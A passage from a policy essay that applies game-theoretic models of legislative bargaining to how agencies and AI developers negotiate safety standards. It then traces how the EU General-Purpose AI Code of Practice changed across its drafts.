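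This part of the argument fits AI developers less well than the rest. A developer learns a great deal about its models by building and selling them, and it would do so under any rule. The Anthropic staff who used Mythos Preview for six weeks before its announcement did not need a drafting privilege as an incentive. That incentive matters for research with little commercial use, such as a careful study of which safeguards fail across the industry.

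Gilligan and Krehbiel's formulas imply that the agency should prefer the closed rule if the bias is below about 1.6, whatever the research costs. If the bias is larger, the agency should prefer the closed rule only if the developer would otherwise skip the research, and if the bias is very large, it should not prefer the closed rule at all.

### Whether the agency can keep its promise

Everything so far depends on the agency leaving the text alone. Once the agency infers from a proposed 7 that the danger is 8, it has every reason to change the 7 to an 8. A developer that expects this will treat the closed rule as an open one and go back to vague statements.

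Gilligan and Krehbiel note that the House makes its promises more believable by giving procedural powers to others, such as the Speaker and the Rules Committee. But Hirsch and Shotts (2012), in *Policy-Specific Information and Informal Agenda Power*, point out that Congress normally chooses the rule after the committee has designed its bill, whereas the model requires the choice to come first. An agency that drafts with a developer's help and then issues the final text on its own authority is in a worse position than the House because nobody else holds it to its promises.

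Economists disagree about whether the agency should keep even a veto. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* finds that a veto usually makes the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme, and the table above shows the same pattern. This happens because the developer distorts its proposals near the fallback for fear of rejection. If the fallback were 0, with no duties at all, there would be almost no distortion. The agency would accept the developer's preferred text for any danger above 1, so the closed rule would be nearly the same as delegation.

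Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, reaches a different answer by letting proposals vary in quality. In that model, a veto beats delegation at any feasible degree of conflict if it deters the informed party from making bad proposals. This seems relevant to safety standards because, besides being too lax, a developer's draft can be vague, unworkable or full of loopholes, and the danger scale doesn't measure those faults.

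The people who draft a standard often don't know the facts themselves. Independent experts, for example, may write the text after talking to developers. *Legislative committees as information intermediaries* (Ambrus, Azevedo and colleagues, 2013) models a committee that has to get its information from a lobbyist before proposing a bill. It finds that a legislature can gain by appointing a biased committee, and that either an open or a closed rule can be better, depending on the lobbyist's bias. The agency then has to consider the preferences of both the drafters and the developers, and neutral drafters are not automatically the best choice.

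### Two informed parties who disagree

In 1989 Gilligan and Krehbiel extended their model to committees whose members have opposing preferences. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules*, reexamined the theory and reached a conclusion much less favourable to closed rules. They found that when members are opposed, an open or somewhat restrictive rule can bring out all of their information, while a closed rule always loses some of it.

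To see how this could work, add an outside evaluator that knows the danger as well as the developer does and wants 1 more than the agency. The developer and the evaluator each report a number without seeing the other's. If the numbers match, the agency sets that standard. If the developer's number is lower, the agency sets a standard 2 points above it, or equal to the evaluator's number if that is higher still. (The rule needs a small adjustment near the top of the scale.)

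Suppose the danger is 6. If both tell the truth, the standard is 6, which is 1 away from what each of them wants. If the developer reports 5 instead, the agency sets 7, which is 2 away from the 5 the developer wanted. Now suppose the danger is 5 and the evaluator exaggerates by reporting 6. The agency receives the same two reports, 5 and 6, and again sets 7. The evaluator wanted 6, so it is 1 away, the same as if it had told the truth. Neither gains by lying, and the agency learns the danger exactly without giving up any control over the text.

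But the agency has to conclude that the danger is 7 after hearing a 5 and a 6. The theory allows any belief when the two numbers differ, because they never do in equilibrium, but it is hard to imagine an official defending that inference. In a reply to Krishna and Morgan, Krehbiel argued that this sort of signalling is distinctly less plausible than the signalling in the earlier models, and pointed to research on Congress in which divided committees go together with more restrictive rules, the opposite of what Krishna and Morgan's result suggests.

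When all the informed people want the same thing, Krishna and Morgan agree with Gilligan and Krehbiel that the closed rule conveys more information than the open rule, although no rule conveys everything. Krishna and Morgan find that this gain in information outweighs the lost control however far apart the preferences are, whereas Gilligan and Krehbiel had found that it does so only up to a limit. According to Hirsch and Shotts, Krehbiel later saw a related result of Krishna and Morgan's as strengthening the case for restrictive rules when there is a single committee.

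In *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2018) tested the theory in the laboratory with two committee members, who advised a legislature about a policy whose consequences only they knew. The legislature decided under either an open rule or a closed rule, where one of the members made the proposal. The experimenters also varied how extreme the members' biases were.

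The members gave useful information despite their biases, and the legislature made better decisions because of it. More extreme biases led to less information. In the fully truthful equilibrium, a moderate increase in bias would not reduce information, so this finding fits Gilligan and Krehbiel's account somewhat better than Krishna and Morgan's. The experiment gives little support for a closed rule, however. The open rule divided the gains more efficiently between the parties, and when biases were less extreme, this outweighed any informational advantage of the closed rule. The model with one drafter recommends restricting amendments precisely when bias is moderate, but the legislature had less reason to do so when a second informed member was present.

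### Knowledge that is useful for only one text

All these models represent knowledge as a single number. Anyone who learns that the danger is 8 can use that fact to write a lax standard, a strict one or anything in between. The informed party therefore fears amendments, because the agency can use what it has learned to write a standard that the informed party dislikes.

Much expertise is useful only for a particular policy. Hirsch and Shotts give the example of a Senate committee that worked out how to design an effective public health insurance plan. Its work did not help senators who wanted a bill without such a plan. An AI developer might similarly work out a monitoring requirement that catches dangerous behaviour without severely slowing its service. An agency that wanted a stricter requirement would have to do the engineering again.

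In Hirsch and Shotts's model, no one has private information. The drafter can put effort into raising a text's quality, which everyone sees and values. Each side's satisfaction is the text's quality minus a penalty for its distance from that side's ideal point. Anyone who amends the text keeps its quality if that quality is transferable, but destroys it if it is policy-specific.

In a worked example, the decision-maker's ideal point is 0, the drafter's is 0.75 and the fallback is 0.5. (This scale has nothing to do with the earlier one.) The penalty is the squared distance, and a drafter that does the work produces a quality that varies at random around an average of 1. The equations in the paper then give the most that the drafter would pay to do the work:

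| Kind of quality | Open rule | Closed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Transferable | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Policy-specific | 1.37 | 1.03 |

When quality is transferable, the closed rule gives the drafter a better incentive, as in Gilligan and Krehbiel's model. Under an open rule, the decision-maker keeps the quality and moves the text to 0, so the drafter gains only its share of a better policy.

With policy-specific quality, the order reverses, and the drafter has more reason to work under the open rule. A decision-maker who amends the text loses its quality, so the drafter no longer needs a closed rule to protect its work. Under the open rule, the drafter aims for a text at about 0.45, and the decision-maker adopts it unless the quality turns out to be less than 0.2, which happens about 18 percent of the time. If the drafter does no work, the decision-maker sets the policy at 0. Under the closed rule,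 a drafter that does no work still gets the fallback of 0.5, which is fairly close to what it wants, so it gains less from producing a good text. If the work reduces the drafter's payoff by 1.2, the drafter does it under the open rule but not under the closed rule.

Hirsch and Shotts prove that with policy-specific quality the decision-maker should always choose the open rule. The result still holds if some quality carries over to amended texts, as long as it falls off quickly. It also holds if only the drafter can carry quality from one text to another, which fairly describes an agency with few engineers facing a developer with many.

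The kind of knowledge a safety standard needs varies by clause. Knowledge of how dangerous a class of models is, or how often they deceive their users, is transferable. Knowledge of how to design a test that works, a reporting form that engineers can fill in or a security measure that doesn't break the product is mostly policy-specific. Much of a detailed standard depends on this second kind, and for those clauses there is little reason to grant a developer's request that nobody amend its draft.

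The developer still has influence under an open rule. The agency in this example would prefer a text at 0 but adopts the one at 0.45, because that text works and the agency has nothing as good at 0. Hirsch and Shotts call this informal agenda power. The agency is better off than with no text, but a developer with excellent drafts will get laxer standards than one with poor drafts.

In the model, an agency also has a reason to work with a drafter that has strong views. If the work takes 1.5 units of effort, a drafter at 0.75 will not do it, but one at 1.5 will, because it cares more about moving the policy. The drafter at 1.5 aims for about 0.56, which is only slightly further from the agency's ideal point. The agency risks nothing by letting this drafter try, since it can discard the result and set 0. The same reasoning applies to a campaign group that wants stricter rules and a developer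 that wants laxer ones.

### What a second informed party would change

Civil society groups usually enter the bargaining as the developer's opponents. In Krishna and Morgan's theory, a second party helps most when it is an opponent, but the theory assumes that this opponent knows the facts. A group that wants strict rules but has never had access to the model can't contradict the developer about how much risk there is, although it can still argue about how much is acceptable.

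An outside evaluator with full access could serve as a second informed party, although its bias might not oppose the developer's. If an evaluator such as METR ever moved toward the developer's ideal point because it depended on the labs it tests, the agency would face something like Krishna and Morgan's committee of like-minded members, which never reveals everything it knows.

Measurement error is a bigger practical obstacle to playing the two parties off against each other. Two honest teams that test the same model will seldom get the same number. If they got 5.8 and 6.1, the rule that keeps both parties truthful in the example above would produce a standard of 7.8. The teams may also test different versions of a model, as happened with Mythos Preview, where an agency would have been wrong to treat the disagreement as proof of lying. Using a second informed party to check the first is safer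 than punishing both when they disagree.

A second party can also compete as a drafter. *Competitive Policy Development* (Hirsch and Shotts, 2015) models factions with different ideologies that each invest in the quality of their own proposals. Competition undermines the informal agenda power a lone drafter would have, because the decision-maker can turn to another workable text. For a civil society group with a limited budget, this is an argument for hiring engineers to write a complete alternative to the developer's most important clauses, because comments asking for something stricter still leave the agency with only one workable draft.

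Even a crude outside test can reduce the agency's error more than the developer's statements do. On the earlier 0 to 10 scale with a bias of 1, if a trusted evaluator can establish only whether the danger is above or below 5, the agency sets the standard at 2.5 or 7.5. Its average squared error is then 2.1, compared with 3.1 when it relies on what the developer says. If the developer also says what it credibly can about where the danger lies within that half of the scale, the error falls to 1.52. That is about what the agency would get from a closed rule, but the agency keeps its right to amend and the text is right on average. If the bias is 2.5 or more, the developer's statements are worthless, but the evaluator's pass-or-fail result still cuts the error from 8.3 to 2.1.

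## Threats to refuse when nobody knows who is bluffing

A developer knows how dangerous its models are, and it also knows whether it would actually reject a draft standard, as Meta did when it refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice. An agency has no way to test whether a developer's threat to refuse is real.

### A developer that may accept 6 or 10

Suppose the agency writes the text and the developer can only accept or refuse it. If the developer refuses, the fallback is 0, meaning no standard. A tough developer has an ideal point of 3 and refuses anything above 6. A flexible developer has an ideal point of 5 and accepts anything up to 10. Only the developer knows which type it is. The agency wants the strictest standard it can get, so a standard of 10 is worth 10 to it and no standard is worth 0.

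If the agency proposes 6, it gets 6 for certain. If it proposes 10, it gets 10 when the developer is flexible and nothing when the developer is tough. If the developer is flexible with probability p, proposing 10 yields 10p on average, which is more than 6 when p is above 60 percent. The agency has no reason to propose anything between 6 and 10, because a tough developer refuses anything above 6 and a flexible one accepts 10.

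An agency that thinks the developer is 80 percent likely to be flexible will therefore propose 10, and one time in five the talks will fail. When they fail, both the agency and the tough developer would have preferred a standard of 5 to no standard. Proposing 10 is still a sound choice for the agency, because it gives a better result on average. If everyone knew what everyone else would accept, a sensible proposer would never make an offer that fails, so this kind of breakdown comes entirely from private knowledge.

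Only the flexible developer gains from the uncertainty. If the agency recognised this developer as flexible, it would propose 10, which the developer dislikes as much as no standard. An agency that thinks the developer is probably tough proposes 6, which is only 1 away from the flexible developer's ideal point. The tough developer gains nothing, because it gets either 6 or no standard and dislikes them equally. The agency loses because, if the two types are equally likely, it would average 8 if it could tell them apart but gets only 6 when it can't.

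A flexible developer therefore has a reason to pretend to be tough. Both types will say that they could never accept more than 6, so the agency can't use that claim to tell which type it is dealing with.

The 60 percent threshold depends on how much the agency minds failure. If its ideal point is 10 and its dissatisfaction is the squared distance from that point, its dissatisfaction is 16 with a standard of 6 and 100 with no standard, so it gambles only when p is above 84 percent. A better fallback lowers the threshold. If existing law already imposes a standard of 2, the tough developer accepts up to 4 and the flexible one up to 8, and an agency that counts each point equally gambles as soon as p exceeds one third. A decent existing law therefore makes failed talks more likely, though less harmful.

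### When a costless threat carries some information

Threats to refuse can sometimes be informative. *Veto Threats* (Matthews, 1989) models a bargain in which one party talks, the other makes a single proposal, and the first then accepts or vetoes it. The first party's message is cheap talk, but it can still convey information if, as far as the proposer knows, that party might prefer the proposer's favourite text to a compromise. Neither developer in the last example has that preference, since both prefer a 6 to a 10.

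Now let the developer's ideal point lie anywhere from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely. The agency's ideal point is 10, the fallback is 0, and both sides' dissatisfaction is the squared distance. The developer either says that it will accept the agency's preferred text or threatens to refuse it. Solving Matthews's model for this case gives the following result:

| Developer's ideal point | Share of developers | Message | Agency proposes | Developer's response |
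|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 7.9 | 21% | Will accept | 10 | Accepts |
| 5 to 7.9 | 29% | Threat | 5.9 | Accepts |
| 2.9 to 5 | 21% | Threat | 5.9 | Accepts |
| Below 2.9 | 29% | Threat | 5.9 | Refuses |

A developer with an ideal point above 7.9 is closer to 10 than to 5.9, so it doesn't want to threaten. Developers between 5 and 7.9 are bluffing. They would accept a 10 if the agency insisted, but they prefer 5.9. The bluff works because developers below 5 make the same threat and mean it, and the agency can't tell the two groups apart.

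The agency's favourite text always passes, because the agency proposes it only to developers that have welcomed it. Matthews notes the irony that only the compromise is ever vetoed. A veto after the agency has compromised therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it bargained badly.

The agency gains only a little from the developer's talk. If the developer couldn't talk, the agency would propose 6.7 to everyone, and a third of developers would refuse. With talk, refusals fall to 29 percent and the agency's average squared error falls from 40.7 to 37.9. More elaborate statements would not help, since Matthews proved that talk can never lead to more than two different proposals. As in other cheap-talk models, there is also an equilibrium in which the proposer ignores the talk.

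For safety standards, the result means that the agency can learn from a threat only if it believes that some developers want rules almost as strict as the agency wants. If every developer wants much laxer rules, the agency should expect all of them to threaten to refuse, including those that would sign. When the group is mixed, the agency learns mainly from the developers that don't threaten.

The best evidence on such threats comes from American presidents' threats to veto bills. *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric* (Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann, 2000) covers 443 bills that Congress passed between 1945 and 1992. Presidents had threatened to veto 106 of them. Congress then gave in completely on 10 of these and made some concessions on 63. It conceded nothing on the other 33, and presidents vetoed all of them.

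Cameron and colleagues compared Matthews's account with a rival theory in which breaking a public pledge harms a president, so a veto threat commits the president to carrying it out. In that theory, a president who has threatened a veto never signs a bill that meets only some of the objections. Cameron and colleagues estimated that presidents did sign such bills in 53 percent of cases where they had threatened a veto, after correcting for having too many vetoed bills in their sample. This fits Matthews's model much better, because presidents in that model use threats to seek a compromise.

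The 33 threats that achieved nothing fit neither theory. In 18 of those cases Congress overrode the veto or came within ten votes of doing so, so it may have seen little need to bargain. The study left out bills that never passed, so it can't show how often a threat killed a bill. The more recent *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress* describes presidents who now routinely threaten vetoes but veto bills far less often than they did 30 years ago.

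State governors can threaten to veto an AI bill while the legislature debates it, much as a company can threaten to reject a code. The company's threat is harder to judge because, unlike a governor, it has no long public record of signing and vetoing bills from which an agency could estimate what it would accept.

### Coming back with another offer

An agency whose draft fails can usually write another one, which gives developers a reason to refuse the first. If the agency opens with a 10 and would fall back to a 6 after a refusal, even a flexible developer refuses the 10 because it expects the 6.

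The more the flexible developer loses by waiting, the further above 6 the agency can set the standard in the first round. In the first example, a standard of 6 is 1 away from the developer's ideal point, and having no standard is 5 away, so the developer gains 4 from a standard of 6. If a round of delay reduces that gain by a tenth, waiting for a 6 is worth 3.6, and the developer will accept up to 6.4 now. If delay halves the gain, the developer will accept up to 8. When new drafts follow quickly, waiting reduces the gain only slightly, so the agency gets barely more than 6, even if it is almost sure that the developer is flexible.

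Ronald Coase described this problem for a seller who can't resist cutting the price for customers who have not yet bought. The customers wait for the cut, and the seller loses its power to charge more. A real deadline or a slow procedure helps the agency, because the developer then has less reason to hold out for the next draft. A long refusal is also better evidence of toughness than a strongly worded letter, because a tough developer gains nothing from a 6 and so loses nothing by waiting, while a flexible developer loses something with every round.

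Political scientists considered this pattern of shrinking demands normal. For example, Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, predicted that Congress would make concessions when it passed a vetoed bill again. Most earlier models of repeated proposals, including those in Charles Cameron's book on vetoes, allowed only two rounds. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, let the proposer keep making proposals indefinitely and found that the proposer's demands can also rise.

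For example, suppose the tough developer's ideal point is 4, the flexible developer's is 7, and the agency's is 10. The agency first proposes slightly less than 4. The tough developer accepts because this is almost exactly what it wants. The flexible developer finds the text too lax and expects the agency to propose 10 next. Since 4 and 10 are equally far from 7, it is willing to refuse and wait. The refusal shows the agency that it faces the flexible developer, so it has no reason to soften its demand. It proposes 10, and the developer accepts.

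Ali and colleagues call this leapfrogging. If players are patient, the agency gets about 4 from the tough developer and 10 from the flexible one, whereas a single text acceptable to both could be no stricter than 8. Leapfrogging is therefore better for the agency when the chance that the developer is flexible is above two thirds. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, a patient proposer can do almost as well as if it could commit in advance to a series of offers.

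Equilibria with shrinking demands often exist alongside the leapfrogging ones, and Ali and colleagues attribute the choice between them to "norms", meaning what each side expects the other to do. If developers expect concessions, the agency can do worse than if it could make only one offer. An agency that habitually softens its second draft may therefore be getting a worse result in every negotiation.

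Leapfrogging itself seems hard to use for safety standards. It requires a company to refuse a text for being too lax, knowing that a much stricter one will follow. Ali and colleagues also assume that an accepted text is final, but agencies revise standards regularly. A tough developer would be foolish to accept a standard of 4 if the agency could raise it to 8 the next year without the developer's consent.

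### Buying consent with exemptions

Besides softening the text, an agency can offer a company a grace period or an exemption. *Rhetoric in legislative bargaining with asymmetric information* (Chen and Eraslan, 2014) analyzes how much threats reveal when the proposer can win votes with such concessions.

The model has three legislators, one of whom is the chair. The other two first send the chair messages, with no direct penalty for bluffing. The chair then proposes a policy and a division of a fixed pot of private benefits, and the proposal passes if at least one of the other two votes for it. In the bargaining over standards, the agency is the chair, two developers are the other members, and the benefits are grace periods and exemptions, which the agency would rather not give away.

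Everyone knows each developer's ideal point, but only the developer knows how much it cares about strictness compared with benefits, that is, how many months of grace would make up for one more point of strictness.

In the simplest case the agency faces one developer, whose consent it needs. In an example from the paper, moved to the 0 to 10 scale, the fallback is 0, the agency wants 10 and the developer wants 2. The developer will accept a 4 without any benefits. Its intensity could be anything from a quarter of the agency's to four times as high. The following is then an equilibrium:

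| Developer's intensity | Message | Agency's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Below the agency's | "Compromise" | 6, with 12% of the available benefits |
| Above the agency's | "Fight" | 4, with no benefits |

The developer accepts either proposal. "Fight" means only that the agency would have to give up too much to move the developer beyond 4, not that the developer will refuse everything.

The developer can't credibly say anything more precise. If the agency offered a larger exemption to developers that claimed to need one, every developer willing to consent in return for an exemption would claim to need the larger one. Chen and Eraslan show that this holds however close the developer's ideal point is to the agency's, unlike in Crawford and Sobel's model.

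With two developers and majority rule, at most one of them can say anything informative, and it can't be a developer for whom the text that the agency can pass without benefits is too strict. Chen and Eraslan prove both results under a technical condition on the distribution of intensities that many common distributions satisfy. When the agency uses benefits to win one developer's vote, the other has to live with the stricter text and gets nothing in return, so every developer wants to be the one that receives them. A developer that says "fight" gives up that chance, so it will say so only if the agency will then retreat to a text that is no worse for it than the fallback. The developer further from the agency usually can't count on this, because even the text without benefits is stricter than it would accept. It therefore always claims to be open to a deal, and the agency learns nothing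 from the claim.

This can leave the agency worse off with two developers than with one. In the example above, its average payoff with one developer is 0.656. Now a second developer joins that wants 2.01 and cares so much about strictness that exemptions can't move it. The agency can now pass a standard of 4.02 with the second developer's vote. The first developer, whose limit is 4, stops saying "fight" because that would lead to a text it dislikes more than the fallback. The agency loses the information, and its payoff falls to 0.642. In another version, the second developer is further away but easy to win over with exemptions, and the payoff is 0.648.

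These losses are only 1 or 2 percent, and a second developer can also help. If everyone knew the intensities, a second developer would never harm the agency, because the agency could win the vote of whichever developer would accept less. In Krishna and Morgan's model, a second informed party never harms the decision-maker either, but both parties know the same facts about the policy, whereas here each developer knows only what it would accept itself.

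Safety standards are rarely set by majority rule among companies. Under a voluntary code, each company has a veto over its own participation, so the one-developer version fits better. This helps the agency because a company with a veto can safely admit that it won't trade. If the agency instead announces that it needs only a few signatures, nearly every company may offer to compromise.

The model's treatment of benefits applies less well to AI safety standards. Chen and Eraslan assume that a benefit has no effect on policy, as when a legislator gets a new bridge in return for a vote on environmental rules. But an exemption from testing weakens the standard itself, and a long grace period leaves dangerous AI systems on the market. An exemption for one developer also hurts its competitors, while in the model no party cares what the others receive. For both reasons, using exemptions to win consent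 has greater drawbacks than the model implies.

### Whether to negotiate exemptions and duties together

An agency could settle the duties first and discuss grace periods later, or put both in one package. If the private knowledge is about intensity, Chen and Eraslan find that the package is always at least as good for the proposer. When the issues are separated, nobody will trade one for the other, so intensity no longer matters. In the one-developer example, separating them would get the agency a 4 and all the benefits, for a payoff of 0.64. The package raises this to 0.656, and it can't do worse because the agency could always propose those same terms as a package.

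A companion paper, *Informational Loss in Bundled Bargaining* (Chen and Eraslan 2012, published in a journal in 2013), assumes instead that everyone knows how intensely the developers care about strictness, but that their ideal points are private. Developers can then convey somewhat more information. In a package deal, each can signal that it will "cooperate", "compromise" or "fight", and both developers' signals can be informative at once.

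A second developer helps the agency in this setting. The proposals are again on a scale where the fallback is 0 and the agency wants 10. In one of the paper's equilibria, if one developer offers to compromise and the other wants to fight, the agency proposes 2.3 and gives the willing developer 30 percent of the benefits. If both offer to compromise, the agency proposes 4.5 and gives one of them only 13 percent, although both may then refuse.

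But when ideal points are private, bundling can hurt the agency in two ways. First, a refusal blocks the whole package. Suppose an agency and a developer both want a common format for reporting accidents, and the agency ties it to a disputed testing duty. If the developer refuses the duty, both lose the format. An agency that fears this will ask for too little. In Chen and Eraslan's example, a proposer with a package avoids the risk of refusal by asking for no change in policy, and gets a payoff of 0. With separate votes, it accepts the risk, asks for a modest change and gets an average payoff of 0.09.

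The other harm is that offering benefits makes honesty less attractive to developers. In the earlier example, the developer's ideal point could be anywhere from 0 to 10, and developers above 7.9 admitted that they would accept a 10. Now the agency can also offer exemptions, and it cares 1.3 times as much about strictness as the developer does. If it believed threats as before, its best response to a threat would be a standard of 6.1 with exemptions worth 25 to the developer, measured in units of squared distance. A developer that wants a 10 would lose about 15 from the laxer standard and gain 25 from the exemptions. Even this developer would threaten to refuse, so the agency could no longer learn anything from threats.

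The agency would then have to make every developer the same offer, and its dissatisfaction would be about 5 percent higher than if it had ruled out exemptions from the start. (The corresponding example in Chen and Eraslan's 2012 draft makes an arithmetic error and lists a compromise that is not the proposer's best offer, but the numbers above support the conclusion.) An agency that cares more than about 1.5 times as much about strictness as the developer does should still keep the exemptions, because it gains more from being able to trade them for consent than it loses in information.

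An agency can sensibly offer a package that includes grace periods if a company's general attitude to regulation is public and the agency is unsure only how much the company would want in return for agreeing. If the agency can't tell whether the company is an ally or an opponent, it may learn more by promising early that no company will get special terms, as long as the companies believe the promise.

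In all these models, a refusal reveals only the preferences of the party that refuses. Chen and Eraslan leave open what happens when the parties trading benefits for policy also have expert knowledge of the policy's consequences, as AI developers do. A company that says it could never accept a certain test may be bluffing about its costs, or it may already know that its next AI model would fail the test.

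## How the EU's Code of Practice was drafted

The AI Act leaves open how developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in these details. For the few companies that train such models, the argument over the Code was largely about what the law would mean in practice.

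Drafting began in autumn 2024, and drafts came out in November, December and March. The final text was published on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline. The second and third drafts include the drafters' notes on what they changed and why, so an outsider can follow much of the bargaining clause by clause.

### Thirteen drafters and no vote

Thirteen outside experts were in charge of writing the text, as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Among them were the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. According to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission's AI Office chose them for their expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests, and gave them organisational support and legal advice.

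Everyone else could only comment, and there was no vote. Most accounts put the number of participants at about 1,000, though some put it at 1,400. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The chairs read the comments and decided on the text, and they warned in the second draft that a clause they had not changed might still be revised.

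The drafting process fell between an open rule and a closed one. Commenters could not replace a clause, but the companies could do more than accept or reject a single text, because they saw three drafts first and could say which parts they would refuse.

The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had to judge the Code adequate. Each company then decided whether to sign, which gave a few large developers more bargaining power than any other commenters had.

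### The fallback in Article 56

Article 56 of the AI Act allowed the Commission to set common rules itself if a code could not be finished by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office found it inadequate. The Commission would do this through an implementing act, a binding measure that puts an existing law into effect. It could also approve a finished code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. A company that disliked the Code therefore had to compare it with the Act and its fines, and possibly with rules that the Commission could write without the companies' agreement.

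In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (June 2025), Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati urged the Commission not to "underplay its hand". Nemitz had recently retired as a Commission director, and Oueslati works at The Future Society, a nonprofit. They pointed out that the Commission could adopt the Code, or even a stricter version, without any signatures. They also wrote that if the Code failed, the Commission would have to propose alternative rules, but the Act says only that the Commission "may" set them.

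What a company expects the Commission to do affects how much it will accept. If it expects common rules as strict as the Code, it gains nothing by refusing to sign. If it expects the Commission to do nothing, it can refuse and argue later about what the Act's general duties mean.

For a time in 2025, companies had some reason to think that refusing the Code might leave them with no enforceable duties for a while. In late May the news service MLex reported that the Commission was considering a pause in the AI Act. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, Torchio and Goodger (2025) say it later emerged that the Commission had contemplated a pause only if the technical standards ran into trouble. By Romer and Rosenthal's logic, a company that expects such a weak fallback will sign only a laxer text.

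### What signing gives a company

ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as the default and straightforward way for a developer to demonstrate compliance. A signatory knows in advance what the AI Office will look for, but does not get immunity. The final Code's objectives, which vice-chair Alexander Zacherl reproduces on the website *Code of Practice* (2025), include the caveat that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

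Torchio and Goodger report two further benefits of signing. The AI Office announced a one-year grace period for signatories that released models after 2 August 2025, and said it would be more lenient with them in proceedings and fines. The grace period had limited value because the Commission could not fine any developer of general-purpose models until August 2026.

According to Nemitz and Oueslati, a company that doesn't sign the Code can use its own assessment methods and safeguards but has to demonstrate that they meet the Act's requirements equally well. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its measures with the Code's and explain the gaps.

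Nemitz and Oueslati add that American courts might treat a failure to follow the Code as negligence, which would expose a non-signatory to damages. The Commission would not control that liability. However, this is a forecast about American tort law, and a company's lawyers might well disagree with it.

### Five provisions in four texts

Much of the commentary describes the Code as a strict first draft that lobbying wore down. The texts show a less regular pattern.

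| Provision | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that every signatory must assess | Six, including discrimination | Five, including discrimination | Four, without discrimination | The same four, plus a structured search for others |
| External evaluation before release | "Sufficient" independent testing | Only for new kinds of risk or where the company lacks expertise | Required unless the model is similar to a safe one | Required, with two exemptions |
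| Whistleblowers | Reporting channels and protection | Detailed duties taken from an EU directive | A ban on retaliation | A sign of a "healthy risk culture" |
| Review of the company's safety framework | Yearly | At least every six months | Yearly, plus a review for each new model | Yearly, or sooner if there is reason for doubt |
| When the AI Office gets the model report | Before release | By release, ideally two weeks earlier | By release | By release, or slightly later if an interim report comes first |

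#### The tiers of risk

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six risks that signatories had to treat as systemic: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; the use of AI to speed up AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The draft said signatories "may" identify others, such as major accidents or mass surveillance.

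The second draft merged AI research into loss of human oversight, leaving five risks on the mandatory list. It also created a separate list of "additional risks for consideration", including privacy violations and child sexual abuse material. Civil society groups objected that this ranked some risks above others. Torchio and Goodger report the criticism that it made large-scale discrimination optional, but the second draft kept discrimination on the mandatory list. The duty on the additional risks became firmer, since signatories now committed to considering them.

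The third draft made discrimination an optional risk, which a company had to assess only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19 objected that developers themselves would decide what was foreseeable.

The safety chapter of the final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) still names four risks that every signatory must assess: hacking, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For other risks, a company must work through broad categories such as public health and fundamental rights and decide which are systemic. This is stricter than a list of optional topics, but discrimination is still not one of the four named risks. Torchio and Goodger overstate the change when they write that the final text removed the taxonomy and no longer distinguishes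 between systemic risks. Their claim also fits poorly with their own advice to broaden the list of risks in the final text's first appendix.

#### External evaluation

The first draft required "sufficient independent expert testing" before deployment, for example by the AI Office or suitable third parties. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* noted at the time that the AI Act does not provide for such audits.

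Developers objected that too few qualified evaluators existed and that compulsory testing could turn into a licensing system. Other participants wanted stricter testing. The second draft required this testing only if the developer could not show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the market, or if it lacked the expertise to test for a risk itself. The drafters also made clear that a developer could disagree with an evaluator's conclusions and release the model anyway.

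In March 2025 the think tank interface (2025) called mandatory external assessment "fiercely contested". The third draft had just moved back towards a stricter rule, making external assessment the default for every systemic risk a company identified, unless the model was as safe as an existing one or derived from one. In return, companies got until November 2025 to find assessors and could reject any who would not protect trade secrets.

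The final text kept the duty to use outside evaluators. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company is exempt only if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or if it cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The first exemption may rarely apply to the most advanced models, because companies release them to do things that earlier models could not. It probably helps established developers more than newcomers. The third draft required a company to know the comparison model well, and assumed that it did for its own models and fully open ones, so a start-up would have had trouble comparing its first model with a rival's closed one.

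#### Whistleblowers

Protection for whistleblowers grew between the first and second drafts, then shrank. The first draft required reporting channels and "appropriate" protection. The second spelled out duties from the EU's whistleblower directive, such as acknowledging a report within seven days and giving feedback within three months.

Some participants then warned that a paraphrase of the directive might conflict with it. In the third draft, the drafters moved those details to a recital (an introductory passage that explains a text). They kept a short promise not to retaliate against workers who told the AI Office about systemic risks. That promise also covered companies with fewer than 50 employees, most of which the directive leaves out.

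The final text dropped the separate commitment to protect whistleblowers, and Torchio and Goodger say that it removed whistleblower protection. But Samwald and colleagues kept the idea in a weaker form, in a measure on "healthy risk culture" that lists refraining from retaliation and telling staff each year about the company's whistleblower policy as examples of such a culture. The whistleblower directive also still applies, because Article 87 of the Act extends it to breaches of the Act whatever the Code contains.

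#### Reviews of the safety framework

Each signatory writes a safety and security framework that sets out how it will manage systemic risks. The first draft required signatories to check every year that their frameworks were adequate and that they were following them. The second draft required these checks every six months and required signatories to give the AI Office a copy of each adequacy review.

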